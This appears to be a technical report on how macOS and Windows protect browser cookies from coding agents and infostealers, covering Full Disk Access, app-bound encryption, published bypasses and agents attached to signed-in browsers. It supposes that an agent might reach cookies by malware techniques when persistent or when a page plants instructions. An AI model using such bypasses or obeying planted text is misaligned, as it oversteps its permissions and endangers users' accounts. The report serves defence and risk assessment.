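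The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) describes how macOS handles a program's attempt to list a protected folder. A background process intercepts the call and passes it to TCC, which first checks whether the responsible app has Full Disk Access, a broad permission that the user turns on in System Settings. If the user picks a file in an Open dialog instead, macOS treats the choice as consent and skips the check. A terminal agent usually opens files by their paths, without a dialog, so it has to pass the check.

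An app with Full Disk Access can read, change, delete and export messages, emails, photos and other data without asking, according to Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*. Full Disk Access doesn't override ordinary file permissions, so an app still can't open a file its user account isn't allowed to read. But users own their browser profiles, so these permissions rarely protect cookies.

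### Where Safari keeps its cookies

Safari keeps its history and bookmarks in `Library/Safari`, but not its cookies, which are in `Cookies.binarycookies`. Older versions of Safari keep this file in `Library/Cookies`. Newer ones keep it in Safari's container, a private folder that macOS gives to a sandboxed app. A rule that blocks an agent only from `Library/Safari` therefore protects the history but not the cookies.

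TCC covers all of these places. Fileside (2024), the maker of a Mac file manager, lists `Library/Safari` and `Library/Cookies` among the folders that require Full Disk Access. It says that Apple doesn't publish the complete list, and that the known entries are mostly data from Apple's own apps.

Unlike Chrome, Safari doesn't encrypt individual cookie values, so an agent that gets past TCC can copy working session cookies without a key from the Keychain.

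Somé and colleagues found that an attacker able only to read files could collect Safari's browsing history. They noted that macOS can restrict such attackers but did not examine TCC. Their attacker could already open Safari's folder, which an agent normally can't do if its terminal has no Full Disk Access.

### The change in macOS 27

Up to macOS 26, a program generally needed no special permission to open the Chrome or Firefox folder in `Library/Application Support`. This exposed every saved Firefox session and left the Keychain as the only barrier to Chrome's.

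The security researcher Reguła reported in *Crossing the Golden Gate* (July 2026) that in a test version of macOS 27, a terminal without Full Disk Access could no longer open Firefox's folder, although it could still open the folder next to it, which belongs to the password manager MacPass. Reguła traced the difference to a list built into macOS that gives, for each app on it, the folders to protect and the developer team whose programs may open them. Apple had previously used the same kind of protection for containers, and now extended it to selected apps that don't have a container.

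An August update to XProtect, the malware protection in macOS, included a fuller list. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) found eight apps on it: Chrome, Brave, Edge, Firefox, the chat program Discord and three cryptocurrency wallets. A few subfolders are exempt, including those that browsers use to communicate with other programs on the computer. Apple wrote in its release notes, which the article quotes, that XProtect may now restrict access to data "commonly targeted by malicious software".

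The restriction reached ordinary users with the final release. BrowserFairy is an app that opens links in the right browser profile. Its help page *macOS 27* tells people who have upgraded that they may need to grant the app access again for Chrome, Firefox, Brave and Edge, even if everything worked before. So the older description of Chrome's folder as open to any program is out of date for macOS 27.

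The user may not notice when macOS blocks a program. Blake Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* describes a related change, in which macOS 27 by default refuses to let one developer's app read another's container. Earlier versions prompted the user, who now has to find the setting under Privacy & Security. Administrator rights may not get past a block. In *Accessing preferences in another app's sandbox*, a developer found that macOS blocked access to a container from Terminal even with `sudo`, which runs a command as the administrator.

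The new protection has several gaps. Opera, Vivaldi and most Electron apps were not on the August list, though Apple can add apps through XProtect updates. The rules name particular folders, so they probably don't cover a profile that the user or a testing tool has created elsewhere. The Eclectic Light Company thought older versions of macOS were unlikely to apply the rules. Those versions remain in use, and Apple issued security updates for macOS 26 and macOS 15 on 9 November 2026, the same day as version 27.2.1, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Golden Gate* (2026).

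Some developers have good reasons to open these folders themselves. In comments on Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, users complained that they could no longer edit Firefox configuration files or recover saved sessions from a terminal. The obvious workaround is to give the terminal Full Disk Access, but this also exposes the files to an agent running in it.

macOS may record a program's actions even when it doesn't block them. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) describes an XProtect service, present since macOS 13, that monitors programs for suspicious behaviour such as opening a browser's support folder. The service appears to report this behaviour to Apple without stopping the program, so it does little to protect a session from an agent that is already reading the folder.

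### How a terminal's permission reaches the agent

A command-line tool has no window in which macOS could ask for permission, so TCC looks for the app responsible for the tool. The Eclectic Light Company's earlier *Privacy* article (2026) calls the path from the tool back to that app the attribution chain. For most tools that a user starts in Terminal, the chain ends at Terminal, and TCC checks Terminal's permissions.

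If Terminal has Full Disk Access, a coding agent started there usually has it too, and so does each program the agent starts. The developer may have given Terminal this access years earlier to make a backup script work. Attackers also use this inherited access in ClickFix scams, in which a web page persuades people to paste a harmful command into Terminal.

The agent's access can therefore depend on which app the developer launches it from. In an editor's built-in terminal, the editor is normally the responsible app. The same agent, with the same settings, might be able to read Safari's cookies in Terminal but not in the editor.

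The Keychain checks the program that makes the request, not the terminal it runs in, so giving Terminal Full Disk Access doesn't add an agent to the access list for the "Chrome Safe Storage" key. The developer would still see a prompt unless that program already had permission.

Programs with Full Disk Access used to be able to change the user's privacy settings. Reguła notes that macOS 27 has moved the database of those settings, so Full Disk Access alone is no longer enough to change them.

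Apple is now making Full Disk Access harder to grant, partly because of agents. Moren (2026), in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, quotes Apple's October announcement that granting it would require "very explicit user action". Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, reports that Apple gave the dangers of AI agents as the reason. Apple warned that the permission can expose browsing history, among other data, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple to Require More Explicit Action for Full Disk Access on Mac*.

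The new controls are in macOS 27.3, which was still in beta in early December. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the November version. When the user adds an app, the default is to select particular folders. To grant access to everything, the user has to choose to bypass the protections, confirm each type of data separately and enter a password. There is no read-only option. Apps in that version could not tell macOS which folders they needed, but a later beta lets them request specific ones, according to *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026).

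The update keeps permissions that users have already granted, so a terminal with Full Disk Access will still have it, and an agent started there will still inherit it. The new screens will mainly help people who set up a new Mac or install a new terminal, and long-time developers may never see them.

### Guarding the key and guarding the file

Chrome keeps its encryption key in the Keychain, so someone who finds the cookie database in a backup or a shared folder still needs the Keychain password to read the cookie values. But a single approved request for the key exposes every cookie in the profile. Google's newer Windows protection also checks the requesting program, and *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) compares it to the way the Keychain works.

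Safari's design protects the file, which also keeps the history and site names private. It doesn't depend on the user making the right choice in a prompt halfway through a task. But macOS enforces TCC only while it is running. If someone copies the cookie file to an unencrypted backup disk and connects that disk to another computer, nothing in the file itself protects the sessions.

The table shows what an agent can get from each browser's default folders, assuming the user hasn't granted access to an individual folder in some other way.

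| Browser and system | Reads files, no Full Disk Access | Reads files with Full Disk Access | Also gets Chrome's Keychain password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, macOS 26 or earlier | Encrypted cookies, readable history | Encrypted cookies, readable history | Working cookies |
| Chrome, macOS 27 | Nothing | Encrypted cookies, readable history | Working cookies |
| Firefox, macOS 26 or earlier | Working cookies | Working cookies | No difference |
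| Firefox, macOS 27 | Nothing | Working cookies | No difference |
| Safari, either system | Nothing | Working cookies | No difference |

On macOS 27, Chrome's cookies are protected by both a restricted folder and a key in the Keychain, and an agent needs access to both to use them. If the terminal has Full Disk Access, the agent can read the folder without any further action by the user, and only the Keychain prompt remains. Safari and Firefox have no such prompt, so for their users the terminal's permission matters more than anything the agent might request later.

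## Windows: from DPAPI to app-bound encryption

Chrome's older protection for its cookie key on Windows uses DPAPI, which decrypts the key for any program the user runs, without a prompt. Chrome 127 introduced app-bound encryption for cookies in July 2024. This adds a service with more rights than the user, which checks where the requesting program is installed before releasing the key.

Infostealer developers got around the check within about two months, and Google has been repairing and extending it since. Some Windows computers still use the older design because the newer one works only with certain Chrome installations.

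### The key in Local State

In the older design, Chrome encrypts each cookie value with a random 256-bit key and puts `v10` in front of the result. It uses DPAPI to encrypt that key for the user and saves the encrypted key in a settings file, `Local State`. This file is in Chrome's `User Data` folder, next to the individual profiles, so they all share one key. In *C4 Bomb*, Novick (2025), a researcher at the security company CyberArk, explains that an infostealer needed only this file, the cookie database and the ability to run as the user to decrypt the cookies.

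A program decrypts data by passing it to DPAPI, which returns the contents. DPAPI checks which user account the program runs under, but not which program it is. DPAPI's keys depend on the user's Windows sign-in, so they are available whenever the user is signed in.

According to Google, DPAPI protects stored data from other users of the computer and from cold boot attacks, in which someone with physical access restarts the machine to get at its data. Novick adds that it works against an attacker who only copies the cookie file with a file-transfer tool. It also gives the cookies on a stolen disk some protection, but the home directory also holds DPAPI's encrypted keys, so a thief with the whole disk could try to guess a weak Windows password.

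DPAPI doesn't protect cookies from programs running as the user, so infostealers could decrypt them easily. A coding agent with only file access gets cookie values it can't read. An agent that can run commands can have DPAPI decrypt the key, without the prompt a Mac would normally show, and then read every cookie in every profile.

### How app-bound encryption makes and releases a key

App-bound encryption depends on the elevation service, a separate program that comes with Chrome. It runs as SYSTEM, a built-in Windows account with very broad rights over the computer. Chromium's notes describe it as a COM server, which means that other programs can call its functions through a standard Windows interface. When Chrome needs a new key, the process is:

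1. Chrome generates a random 256-bit key.
2. It sends the key to the elevation service.
3. The service asks Windows where the requesting program is installed, and attaches that path to the key.
4. The service encrypts the two together with the user's DPAPI keys, then encrypts the result again with SYSTEM's.
5. Chrome saves the doubly encrypted key in `Local State`.
6. Chrome encrypts cookie values with the original key and writes `v20` in front of each.

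The next time Chrome starts, it sends the encrypted key back to the service. The service removes the SYSTEM layer, then removes the user's layer while acting on the user's behalf. It compares the recorded path with the path of the program making the request, and returns the key only if they match.

Ordinary programs can't remove the SYSTEM layer, so they have to go through the service. The user's layer stops someone with another account on the same computer from submitting a copied key to the service. Novick found that Google's Chrome also scrambles the key with a fixed value stored in the program, a step missing from the open-source code. Like the constant key on Linux, this only obscures the key, since anyone who studies the program can find the value.

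The service releases the key to Chrome, which decrypts the cookies itself. Chrome therefore has to hold the key in its own memory, where other programs run by the same user may be able to read it.

### A check on the folder

The elevation service checks a program's location, whereas the Mac's Keychain checks its code signature. The service ignores parts of the path, including the program's file name and any version number in the last folder (Chromium, 2022). Without this leeway, an update that changed the version folder would lock Chrome out of its own cookies. The service rejects programs on network drives.

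A program's location is useful evidence only because Windows normally requires administrator rights to write to `Program Files`, where Chrome is usually installed. Chromium's developer notes warn that the location check is safe only for programs in a trusted folder such as this. Elsewhere, an attacker could easily pass the check by putting a file in the right place.

The service stores a protection level with each encrypted key, to record how strictly it must check the next request. The source has three usable levels:

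- **None** ties the data to the user, as DPAPI does, and involves no check on the program.
- **Old path validation** works only for data that the service encrypted earlier. The service refuses to use it for new data.
- **Path validation** is the current level, and Chrome uses it for the cookie key.

The level is stored with the data, so Google could add a stricter level without making existing keys unreadable. It has already retired one version of the path check this way.

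### Which data and browsers it covers

Google planned to start with cookies and then extend the protection to passwords, payment data and other persistent sign-in tokens. Chromium's *Quarterly Updates*, the developers' own record, confirms the launch for cookies. The team began experimenting with app-bound encryption for sign-in tokens at the end of 2024, and in autumn 2025 it was still advising other teams on extending it to other data. It hasn't announced a completed launch for passwords in these updates. A saved value that starts with `v20` has the newer protection wherever Chrome stores it, so the prefix is the best guide to what is covered.

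App-bound encryption doesn't protect data that Chrome never encrypted, such as browsing history. It also doesn't protect sign-in tokens that a web application keeps in site storage instead of cookies.

Microsoft Edge also has app-bound encryption, which Microsoft's *Enable Application Bound Encryption* lists as available on Windows from version 127 and on by default. Chromium browsers share the underlying code, and McCammon and Lambert, in *Stealers evolve to bypass Google Chrome’s new app-bound encryption*, describe the protection as applying to them generally, but each browser must also install its own elevation service. Electron apps don't normally have one, so an app whose developer has turned on cookie encryption still relies on DPAPI. Firefox still stores its cookies in plain text on Windows.

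### When Chrome goes back to DPAPI

Chromium (2022) lists the situations in which Chrome can't fully use app-bound encryption. In those situations, new cookies get a key that only DPAPI protects. The effect on existing `v20` cookies depends on the situation.

| Situation | Existing `v20` cookies |
|---|---|
| Chrome installed for one user, not the whole computer | Unreadable |
| Profile in a folder other than the default | Unreadable while Chrome uses that folder |
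| Policy that turns the protection off | Still readable |
| Profile that moves between computers | Readable only on the computer that encrypted them |
| Chrome or its profile not on a local disk | May still be readable |

The first situation arises when people without administrator rights install Chrome in their own home directory. This kind of installation has no elevation service. The path check would not help there anyway, since any program the user runs could write to Chrome's folder.

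Testing tools such as Playwright and Puppeteer usually give the browser a fresh profile in a temporary folder. If a developer or an agent signs in to a site there, only DPAPI protects the new session, even if the developer's everyday profile on the same computer has `v20` cookies.

When Chrome uses a non-default folder, Chromium's source file (2024) treats the app-bound key as "temporarily unavailable". Chrome keeps the encrypted key instead of replacing it, so it can read the old cookies when it uses the default folder again.

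Chrome originally kept using app-bound encryption for new data after an organisation had turned it off, until someone reset Chrome's local settings. Chromium's *Never encrypt with app-bound if not fully supported* changed this so that Chrome immediately uses the older method for new data. The change doesn't convert existing values, so one database can contain some values encrypted with each method.

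### The cost to organisations

App-bound encryption doesn't work with roaming profiles, which are user profiles that follow an employee from one computer to another. According to a comment in Chromium's source, this is because SYSTEM's DPAPI key belongs to the machine and doesn't travel with the profile. A second computer would receive cookies it couldn't decrypt, and the employee would have to sign in everywhere again.

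Chrome tries to detect such profiles and go back to DPAPI. It checks separately for FSLogix, a Microsoft product that stores user profiles centrally, because Windows doesn't report these profiles as roaming. But it looks only for FSLogix's entry in the registry, Windows' settings database, so a computer with that entry loses app-bound encryption even if the user has an ordinary local profile.

Organisations can also turn app-bound encryption off with the `ApplicationBoundEncryptionEnabled` policy. Microsoft's page on the Edge version warns that "unknown and potentially hostile apps" can then retrieve the encryption keys. Microsoft accepts three reasons for turning the encryption off: another program has a legitimate need for the browser's data, users must be able to move encrypted data between computers, or the browser's program files change or move. The policy covers the whole browser, so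 an administrator can't exempt a single profile.

When the elevation service rejects a program, Chrome records event 257 in the Windows Application log. Google introduced the event to help administrators find incompatible software. Like several other logs, it could also help detect theft, by revealing a program that should not be requesting the key. An attacker who gets the key without failing the check does not trigger this event.

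Users can also lose their sessions if the key breaks. Chrome treats most failures as temporary and keeps the encrypted key in case it works later. The 2024 source file includes an option, off by default, to generate a new key after certain permanent failures. Chrome can't read the old cookies with a new key, so replacing the key too readily would sign users out unnecessarily.

### What Google claimed, and the first bypasses

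Google presented app-bound encryption as a way to make theft harder, and expected attackers to look for bypasses. It claimed that malware running as the user would now also need either SYSTEM's rights or a way to inject code into Chrome, which means making Chrome run that code as if it were its own. Google argued that legitimate programs have no reason to inject code. Antivirus software watches for injection, so Google expected more thefts to be caught. It thought organisations whose employees can't run downloads as administrators would benefit most.

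In its update for the third quarter of 2024, Chrome's security team reported an "extremely marked decrease" in detected cookie theft on Windows but said it expected attackers to adapt. The team published no figure, and the number of detected thefts would also fall if the malware became harder to detect.

BleepingComputer reported that by September 2024 the developers of six infostealers were advertising bypasses. One researcher tested Lumma on Windows 10 and obtained cookies from Chrome 129, then the latest version. Another confirmed that the Lumma and Vidar bypasses both worked. The developers of a third program, Lumar, first released a version that needed administrator rights and soon replaced it with one that didn't. Lumma's developers told customers that their new method also didn't need administrator rights and would make detection less likely.

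Google replied that it had expected attackers to move to more observable techniques, such as injection and memory scraping (searching a running program's memory for secrets). But its July announcement hadn't mentioned memory scraping, which turned out to be the hardest technique to observe. McCammon and Lambert of the security company Red Canary found that it produced nothing their sensors on customers' computers could detect, although they could still catch the malware through its other behaviour. They also considered the technique fragile, because the cookies' position in memory can change with each browser version.

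Elastic Security Labs' *Katz and Mouse Game* concludes that the protection "raised the bar", since many infostealer developers had to write new code to stay in business. In October 2024, Alexander Hagenah published a bypass tool on GitHub. It used roughly the same methods as the malware, according to Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection*. Since then, anyone who can download and run a program has been able to use the tool instead of writing their own bypass, and so has a coding agent with command access and an internet connection.

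### Administrator rights and CVE-2025-34092

An attacker with administrator rights can bypass app-bound encryption by placing a program in Chrome's own folder so that it passes the path check, replacing the elevation service, or doing the service's work as SYSTEM. Turning the protection off by policy also takes administrator rights, and McCammon and Lambert found a few samples of an infostealer called Exela that seemed to try it. Google acknowledged from the start that malware with elevated rights could bypass the protection. It said organisations should not let employees run downloaded files as administrators.

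The path check nevertheless became the subject of a dispute. On 2 July 2025, two days after Novick's article appeared, the security company VulnCheck assigned three CVEs (public identifiers for security flaws) to attacks the article described. VulnCheck's *Google Chrome AppBound Encryption Downgrade and Authentication Bypass* rates them together as critical. One of them, CVE-2025-34092, concerned a program that impersonates Chrome by running from a matching path. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34092* (2025) records a severity of 9.3 out of 10, on the assumption that the attacker needs only low privileges.

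All three identifiers are now marked "rejected". NVD's *CVE-2025-34092* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the reason as "Neither filed by Chrome nor a valid security vulnerability." The first half of that reason is procedural, since Google normally assigns the identifiers for flaws in Chrome.

The second half also seems right for the path check. Novick wrote that impersonating Chrome took administrator rights, because the program had to be in Chrome's folder. Anyone with those rights can act as SYSTEM and decrypt the key without impersonating Chrome, so the high score rested on a mistake about who could carry out the attack. The check is still a weak test of a program's identity, and the whole arrangement depends on the permissions of one folder.

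### Two attacks that needed no special rights

The same reason for rejection is harder to accept in the other two cases, because Novick carried out both attacks with an ordinary user's rights.

NVD's *CVE-2025-34090* (2025) describes a downgrade from app-bound encryption to DPAPI. Chrome finds the elevation service through settings that the user's own programs can override, and if it can't find the service, it falls back to DPAPI. Existing cookies become unreadable, so the attacker has to wait for the user to sign in to sites again, but any program run by that user can decrypt the new cookies. The user might notice suddenly having to sign in everywhere, though many people would blame an update. Google accepted the report for investigation within a day, in December 2024. Novick's timeline lists no fix.

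NVD's *CVE-2025-34091* (2025) concerns the encryption itself. Novick first tried to change the path recorded inside the encrypted key to point to a folder any user could write to. This failed because DPAPI signs its data and rejects altered copies. DPAPI also encrypts data in 16-byte blocks and fills out the last block with padding. Windows logged one error when the padding was invalid and another when the padding was valid but the signature wasn't.

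In a padding oracle attack, an attacker submits many altered copies of the encrypted data and uses the error each one produces to work out the contents without the key. Novick's attack took about 16 hours and removed the SYSTEM layer of encryption from the cookie key. That left only the user's layer, which any program running as the user can remove through DPAPI.

The attack could also expose secrets unrelated to Chrome. The service would try to decrypt SYSTEM's data for any user who asked, so the same method worked on other data that Windows had encrypted for SYSTEM, including passwords saved for scheduled tasks. In this respect, app-bound encryption made computers less safe.

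Novick reported the problem to Microsoft and Google. In April 2025, Microsoft declined to fix it because it thought the attack had little practical use. Google had a partial fix in Chrome by June 2025, but left it off by default. VulnCheck's advisory lists only Chrome 127 to 129 as affected, which must be too narrow if Google was still working on the flaw nine months after releasing version 129.

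Chrome's team reported in October 2025 that it had fixed a vulnerability to a padding oracle attack in app-bound encryption. It had earlier begun testing a different Windows system for storing the key, to prevent cryptographic attacks on DPAPI. The elevation service can also re-encrypt an existing key and return it, so Google can introduce a stronger format without signing everyone out.

Google does treat some weaknesses in app-bound encryption as vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12439* (2025) describes one that could let a local attacker obtain sensitive information from memory. Chrome's team registered it, rated it medium severity and fixed it in Chrome 142.

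### Taking the key from a running browser

The elevation service can't prevent theft from Chrome's memory, because it has already released the key by then. In early 2025 Google was testing memory encryption against this. By October it had turned on what it calls process-bound encryption, which makes secrets harder to find by inspecting the browser's memory.

In March 2026 Gen Digital, the company behind Norton antivirus, described VoidStealer, an infostealer that could still get the key. According to Securitricks' *VoidStealer* (2026), the malware attaches itself to the browser as a debugger, a tool programmers use to pause and examine a program, and copies the key during the brief moment when it is unencrypted. Chrome has to decrypt the key to use it, so encrypting memory at other times shortens the opportunity but can't remove it.

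VoidStealer bypasses app-bound encryption without higher privileges or code injection, which contradicts Google's claim that malware would need one or the other. VPNCentral's *New VoidStealer variant bypasses Chrome ABE without injection or admin rights* reports that, according to Gen Digital, VoidStealer was the first malware seen in use to do this. That is doubtful, since infostealers were already copying cookies out of Chrome's memory in 2024. VoidStealer may have been the first to take the key itself this way, which is more useful to an attacker because the key decrypts every `v20` cookie saved on disk.

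Google's next defence is process isolation, which is meant to stop some local malware from interacting with Chrome at all. Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, announced a first version in April, only for people who turned on an experimental setting. Microsoft's recommended settings for organisations that use Edge 151 go further, enforcing both process isolation and app-bound encryption. Microsoft warns that process isolation can break software that injects code into the browser. Some security and accessibility products do this, so Google was too optimistic in saying that legitimate software shouldn't do so.

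Other attacks don't need the key because they obtain cookies from Chrome after it has decrypted them. SpecterOps' *Dough No! Revisiting Cookie Theft* (2025) lists malicious extensions and remote debugging among the methods that still worked in August 2025.

Infostealers remained in use after app-bound encryption was introduced. In August 2026, Anthropic identified the malware behind the stolen Claude sessions. The Windows malware included Lumma, Vidar and StealC, all of which had adapted to the new encryption in autumn 2024. Anthropic didn't say which browsers the sessions came from, so some sessions may have had weaker protection or none.

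### What changes for an agent on Windows

App-bound encryption protects cookies better against a coding agent that follows normal programming practice than against malware. Suppose a developer asks an agent to download a report from a website that requires a login. The agent might look for a library that imports cookies from Chrome, as many scripts used to do. Under the older design, the library could get the key through DPAPI and decrypt the cookies without the developer noticing. That method fails on `v20` cookies, so the agent would have to use a malware technique to read them.

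An agent might still do that if someone has planted instructions in a page it reads, or if it is very persistent about finishing the task. The attempt would at least look suspicious in a log of its commands, whereas ordinary programs call DPAPI all the time.

Running an agent in a terminal opened as administrator removes much of this protection. The agent inherits the terminal's rights, so it could use the bypasses that an ordinary user's programs can't. Developers sometimes open such a terminal to install one package and then leave it running.

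### Agents in the Windows Subsystem for Linux

Many developers on Windows run their coding agents in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which provides a Linux environment inside Windows. Although the current version of WSL runs in a virtual machine, by default it gives Linux programs access to the Windows drives, with the C: drive at `/mnt/c`. An agent in WSL can therefore normally open the developer's Windows home directory, including the browser profiles in it.

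An agent that can only read files can read Firefox's cookies and use them as they are. It can also read Chrome's history and `Local State`, but it can't decrypt Chrome's cookie values, whether they begin with `v10` or `v20`. Chrome on Windows normally locks its cookie database while running, so copying the file may fail until the user closes the browser.

By default, WSL also lets Linux programs start Windows programs, which run under the developer's Windows account. An agent with command access in WSL therefore usually has command access in Windows too. Although Linux has no DPAPI, the agent can use a Windows program to have DPAPI decrypt the older key, which protects the `v10` cookies. For `v20` cookies, it faces the same path check as any other program.

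An agent running as root, the Linux administrator, can override file permissions inside Linux, but it doesn't become an administrator in Windows. Windows still applies the developer's own permissions to files on the Windows drives. Those permissions already allow the agent to read the browser profile, because the developer owns it.

A developer can turn off both the shared drives and the ability to start Windows programs from WSL. If the drives stay shared, the agent can still read the browser profile, including every Firefox session. A rule that blocks the agent from Chrome's folder by its Windows path may also fail in WSL, where the folder's path begins with `/mnt/c`.

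A browser installed inside WSL follows the Linux rules. WSL usually has no keyring service running, so Chrome there is likely to encrypt its cookies with the published constant key. Sessions in that browser have weaker protection than sessions in Chrome for Windows on the same computer.

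## Reaching a signed-in browser while it runs

Encryption can protect a cookie on disk, but the browser has to decrypt it before sending it because the website needs the original value. A program that can control an open browser can therefore use the owner's email or code host without decrypting any files. The requests come from the owner's own browser and internet address, so the sites have little to distinguish them from the owner's normal activity.

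This kind of access normally ends when the browser closes or the program disconnects, whereas a thief can use a copied cookie on another computer until it expires. But some ways of controlling a browser also let the program read and keep the cookie values.

### Remote debugging and why developers need it

Chrome's remote debugging interface lets another program inspect and control the browser. The program can list the open tabs, read the pages, run scripts in them and take screenshots. It can also retrieve cookies, including those marked HttpOnly, which scripts in a page can't read.

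Developers routinely use a browser's debugging interface. A code editor can use it to pause a page's script at a chosen line, and a testing tool can use it to fill in a form and check the result. Coding agents need it too, because an agent that has just written a web page can't tell from the code alone whether a button works.

The program that starts Chrome can connect to it through a pipe, a private channel between two programs, or through a port, a numbered address on the computer. The port is riskier. In *Chrome DevTools for agents*, the guide to a tool that connects agents to Chrome, Google warns that any application on the machine can connect to an open debugging port and control the browser. It advises against visiting sensitive sites while the port is open.

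### The change in Chrome 136

Attackers could start the user's own copy of Chrome with debugging turned on and request the cookies through this interface. App-bound encryption didn't prevent this, because the program requesting the key was Chrome itself.

Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reported that account hijacking through cookie theft had fallen substantially since Google introduced app-bound encryption, but that more attackers were now using remote debugging, a method discussed publicly since 2018. Harris cited Google's internal data for the increase but gave no figures.

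Google responded in Chrome 136, which reached the stable channel on 29 April 2025 (Google, *Chrome 136*, 2025). On Windows, macOS and Linux, Chrome now ignores the launch switches for remote debugging if they would apply to its default data directory, the folder that holds the user's normal profiles. To debug Chrome, a program has to choose a different directory, which normally starts with no sessions in it.

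Harris adds that a separate directory uses a different encryption key. This is most accurate on Windows, where the key is stored in the directory's own `Local State` file. On macOS and Linux, the Keychain item and keyring entry don't depend on the directory, so the protection seems to come mostly from the new directory being empty.

The change protects only sessions the user already has. If a developer signs in to a site in the separate browser, any program that can reach the debugging port can use that session.

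Chrome for Testing, which Google publishes for automated tests, still behaves as Chrome did before. Harris recommends it for automation. The exemption does little harm as long as people use that browser only for tests, because it doesn't open their normal Chrome profile. Other Chromium builds may also lack the protection, because the check is permanent in the source code for Google-branded Chrome but depends on a variable meant for testing in Chromium-branded builds. An organisation that doesn't need remote debugging can turn it off entirely by policy.

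In August, SpecterOps consultant Gomez (2026) showed in *Return of the Cookie Monster* that an attacker who can run code on the computer can still turn on remote debugging in a browser that is already open.

### Attaching an agent to the open browser

Chrome 136 left developers without an easy way to let an agent work in their everyday browser. Google announced one on 11 December 2025 in *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP*. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. The Chrome DevTools MCP server is a small program on the developer's computer that passes the agent's requests to Chrome. Google now calls the product Chrome DevTools for agents, and released version 1.0 in May 2026.

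By default, the server starts a separate copy of Chrome with its own profile. Attaching it to the developer's browser takes several steps:

1. The developer turns on remote debugging on a special page in Chrome. It is off by default.
2. The developer sets the server to connect to the open browser.
3. The server requests a connection, and Chrome displays a dialog in which the developer can allow or refuse it.
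4. While the connection is active, Chrome displays a banner saying that automated test software is controlling it.

Google first announced the feature for Chrome 145, but Google's current settings guide gives version 144 as the minimum.

The dialog appears each time the server requests a debugging session. Google mentions no time limit after that, so one click on "Allow" presumably covers everything the agent does until the connection ends.

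The developer also can't use the dialog to approve one site and refuse another. According to Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*, the agent gets access to all data in the browser profile, including open tabs, cookies and site storage. If several profiles are active, the server connects to the one Chrome treats as the default. A developer who keeps work and personal accounts in separate profiles should check which profile is the default before approving the connection.

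Google advises using this mode "only with agents you trust". That is sensible, but it addresses only part of the risk. A trustworthy agent may still read a page where someone has planted instructions while using a browser that is signed in to the user's accounts.

Developers still have good reasons to attach an agent to a signed-in browser. Google's example is a company dashboard behind single sign-on, where the agent can't get past the login page. Some sites also reject sign-ins from automated browsers, so the developer signs in by hand and then lets the agent take over.

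Google also presents the feature as a way for an agent to "bypass sandbox limitations" by inheriting the developer's tabs and extensions. If a developer sandboxes an agent so that it can't open the home directory, then attaches it to the browser, the agent still can't read the cookie database, but it can use the accounts those cookies give access to.

The server has settings that narrow this access. A developer can block particular web addresses or, from Chrome 149, allow only those on a list. Other settings stop the agent from running scripts and hide some sensitive network headers, the part of a web request that carries cookies. All of these settings are off by default. The list of allowed addresses is probably the most useful, since it can keep an agent that needs one dashboard away from the developer's email.

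Google's guides don't quite agree on what data Google receives. The auto-connect guide says the server sends no browser data, session tokens or telemetry to Google, but the product's main guide says Google collects usage statistics by default and that the performance tools may send it the URLs of pages they test. The auto-connect guide's statement also covers only the server, and the agent normally sends what it reads to the company that runs its AI model.

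### Agents that work through an extension

A browser extension runs inside the user's profile, so an agent can use one to reach the signed-in browser without the user opening a debugging port. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer such extensions for their coding agents.

Claude Code can connect to an extension called Claude in Chrome. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then shares the browser's login state and can use any site where the user is already signed in. It works in new tabs in a visible window. If it reaches a login page, it pauses so the user can sign in, and can then use that account too.

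Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", the user approves or rejects Claude's actions. In "Automatically approve", Claude checks its own actions for safety and asks the user only when it needs to. In "Skip all approvals", Claude neither checks nor asks. "Automatically approve" is the default in the extension's newer side panel.

Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which a classifier (a model that judges whether an action is safe) can approve a browser action. The extension then skips its own check for that site, unless the user has written a rule that denies Claude access to a site. Claude can therefore work in an account on a site that the user never approved by name.

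Anthropic adds some limits that apply on every site. Even on a site the user has set to "always allow", Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Anthropic also bars it from making purchases and permanently deleting emails or files. The guide applies some of these requirements to every mode, which seems to conflict with its description of "Skip all approvals". Most of the limits concern actions, so they do little to stop Claude from reading private messages on a site it is allowed to use.

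A project can contain settings for Claude Code, but Claude Code ignores a project's setting to turn on the browser connection. Anthropic doesn't want a downloaded repository to be able to connect Claude to the user's browser.

By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks the user for permission before it uses each new website. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the user can allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently or refuse. Another setting turns off these questions for all sites, and OpenAI labels it an elevated risk. Codex must ask every time it reads the browsing history, and the user can't grant this access permanently. This is a reasonable precaution because the history can include pages the user visited on other signed-in devices.

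OpenAI's software, not Chrome, enforces these site-by-site choices. During installation, Chrome may ask the user to let the Codex extension read and change data on all websites and use the page debugger. A flaw in OpenAI's software could therefore expose accounts on sites the user had refused.

These extensions are now widely used. The store page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT* extension, which appears to be the Codex extension under a new name, listed 11 million users in early December 2026. OpenAI's desktop app also includes a browser that keeps its own state and doesn't use the Chrome profile. OpenAI recommends this browser for local development and public pages.

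Microsoft's Playwright also has an extension that connects an agent to the user's existing tabs. Playwright's *Connecting to Browsers* recommends it for skipping single sign-on and two-factor logins. By default the user picks a tab and approves each connection, but a developer can set up a token to skip the approval. The agent can presumably take the chosen tab to another site, where the same profile may also be signed in.

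| Route | What the user approves | How long it lasts | Accounts within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's attach option | The whole connection | Until the connection ends, as far as Google states | All those signed in within the connected profile |
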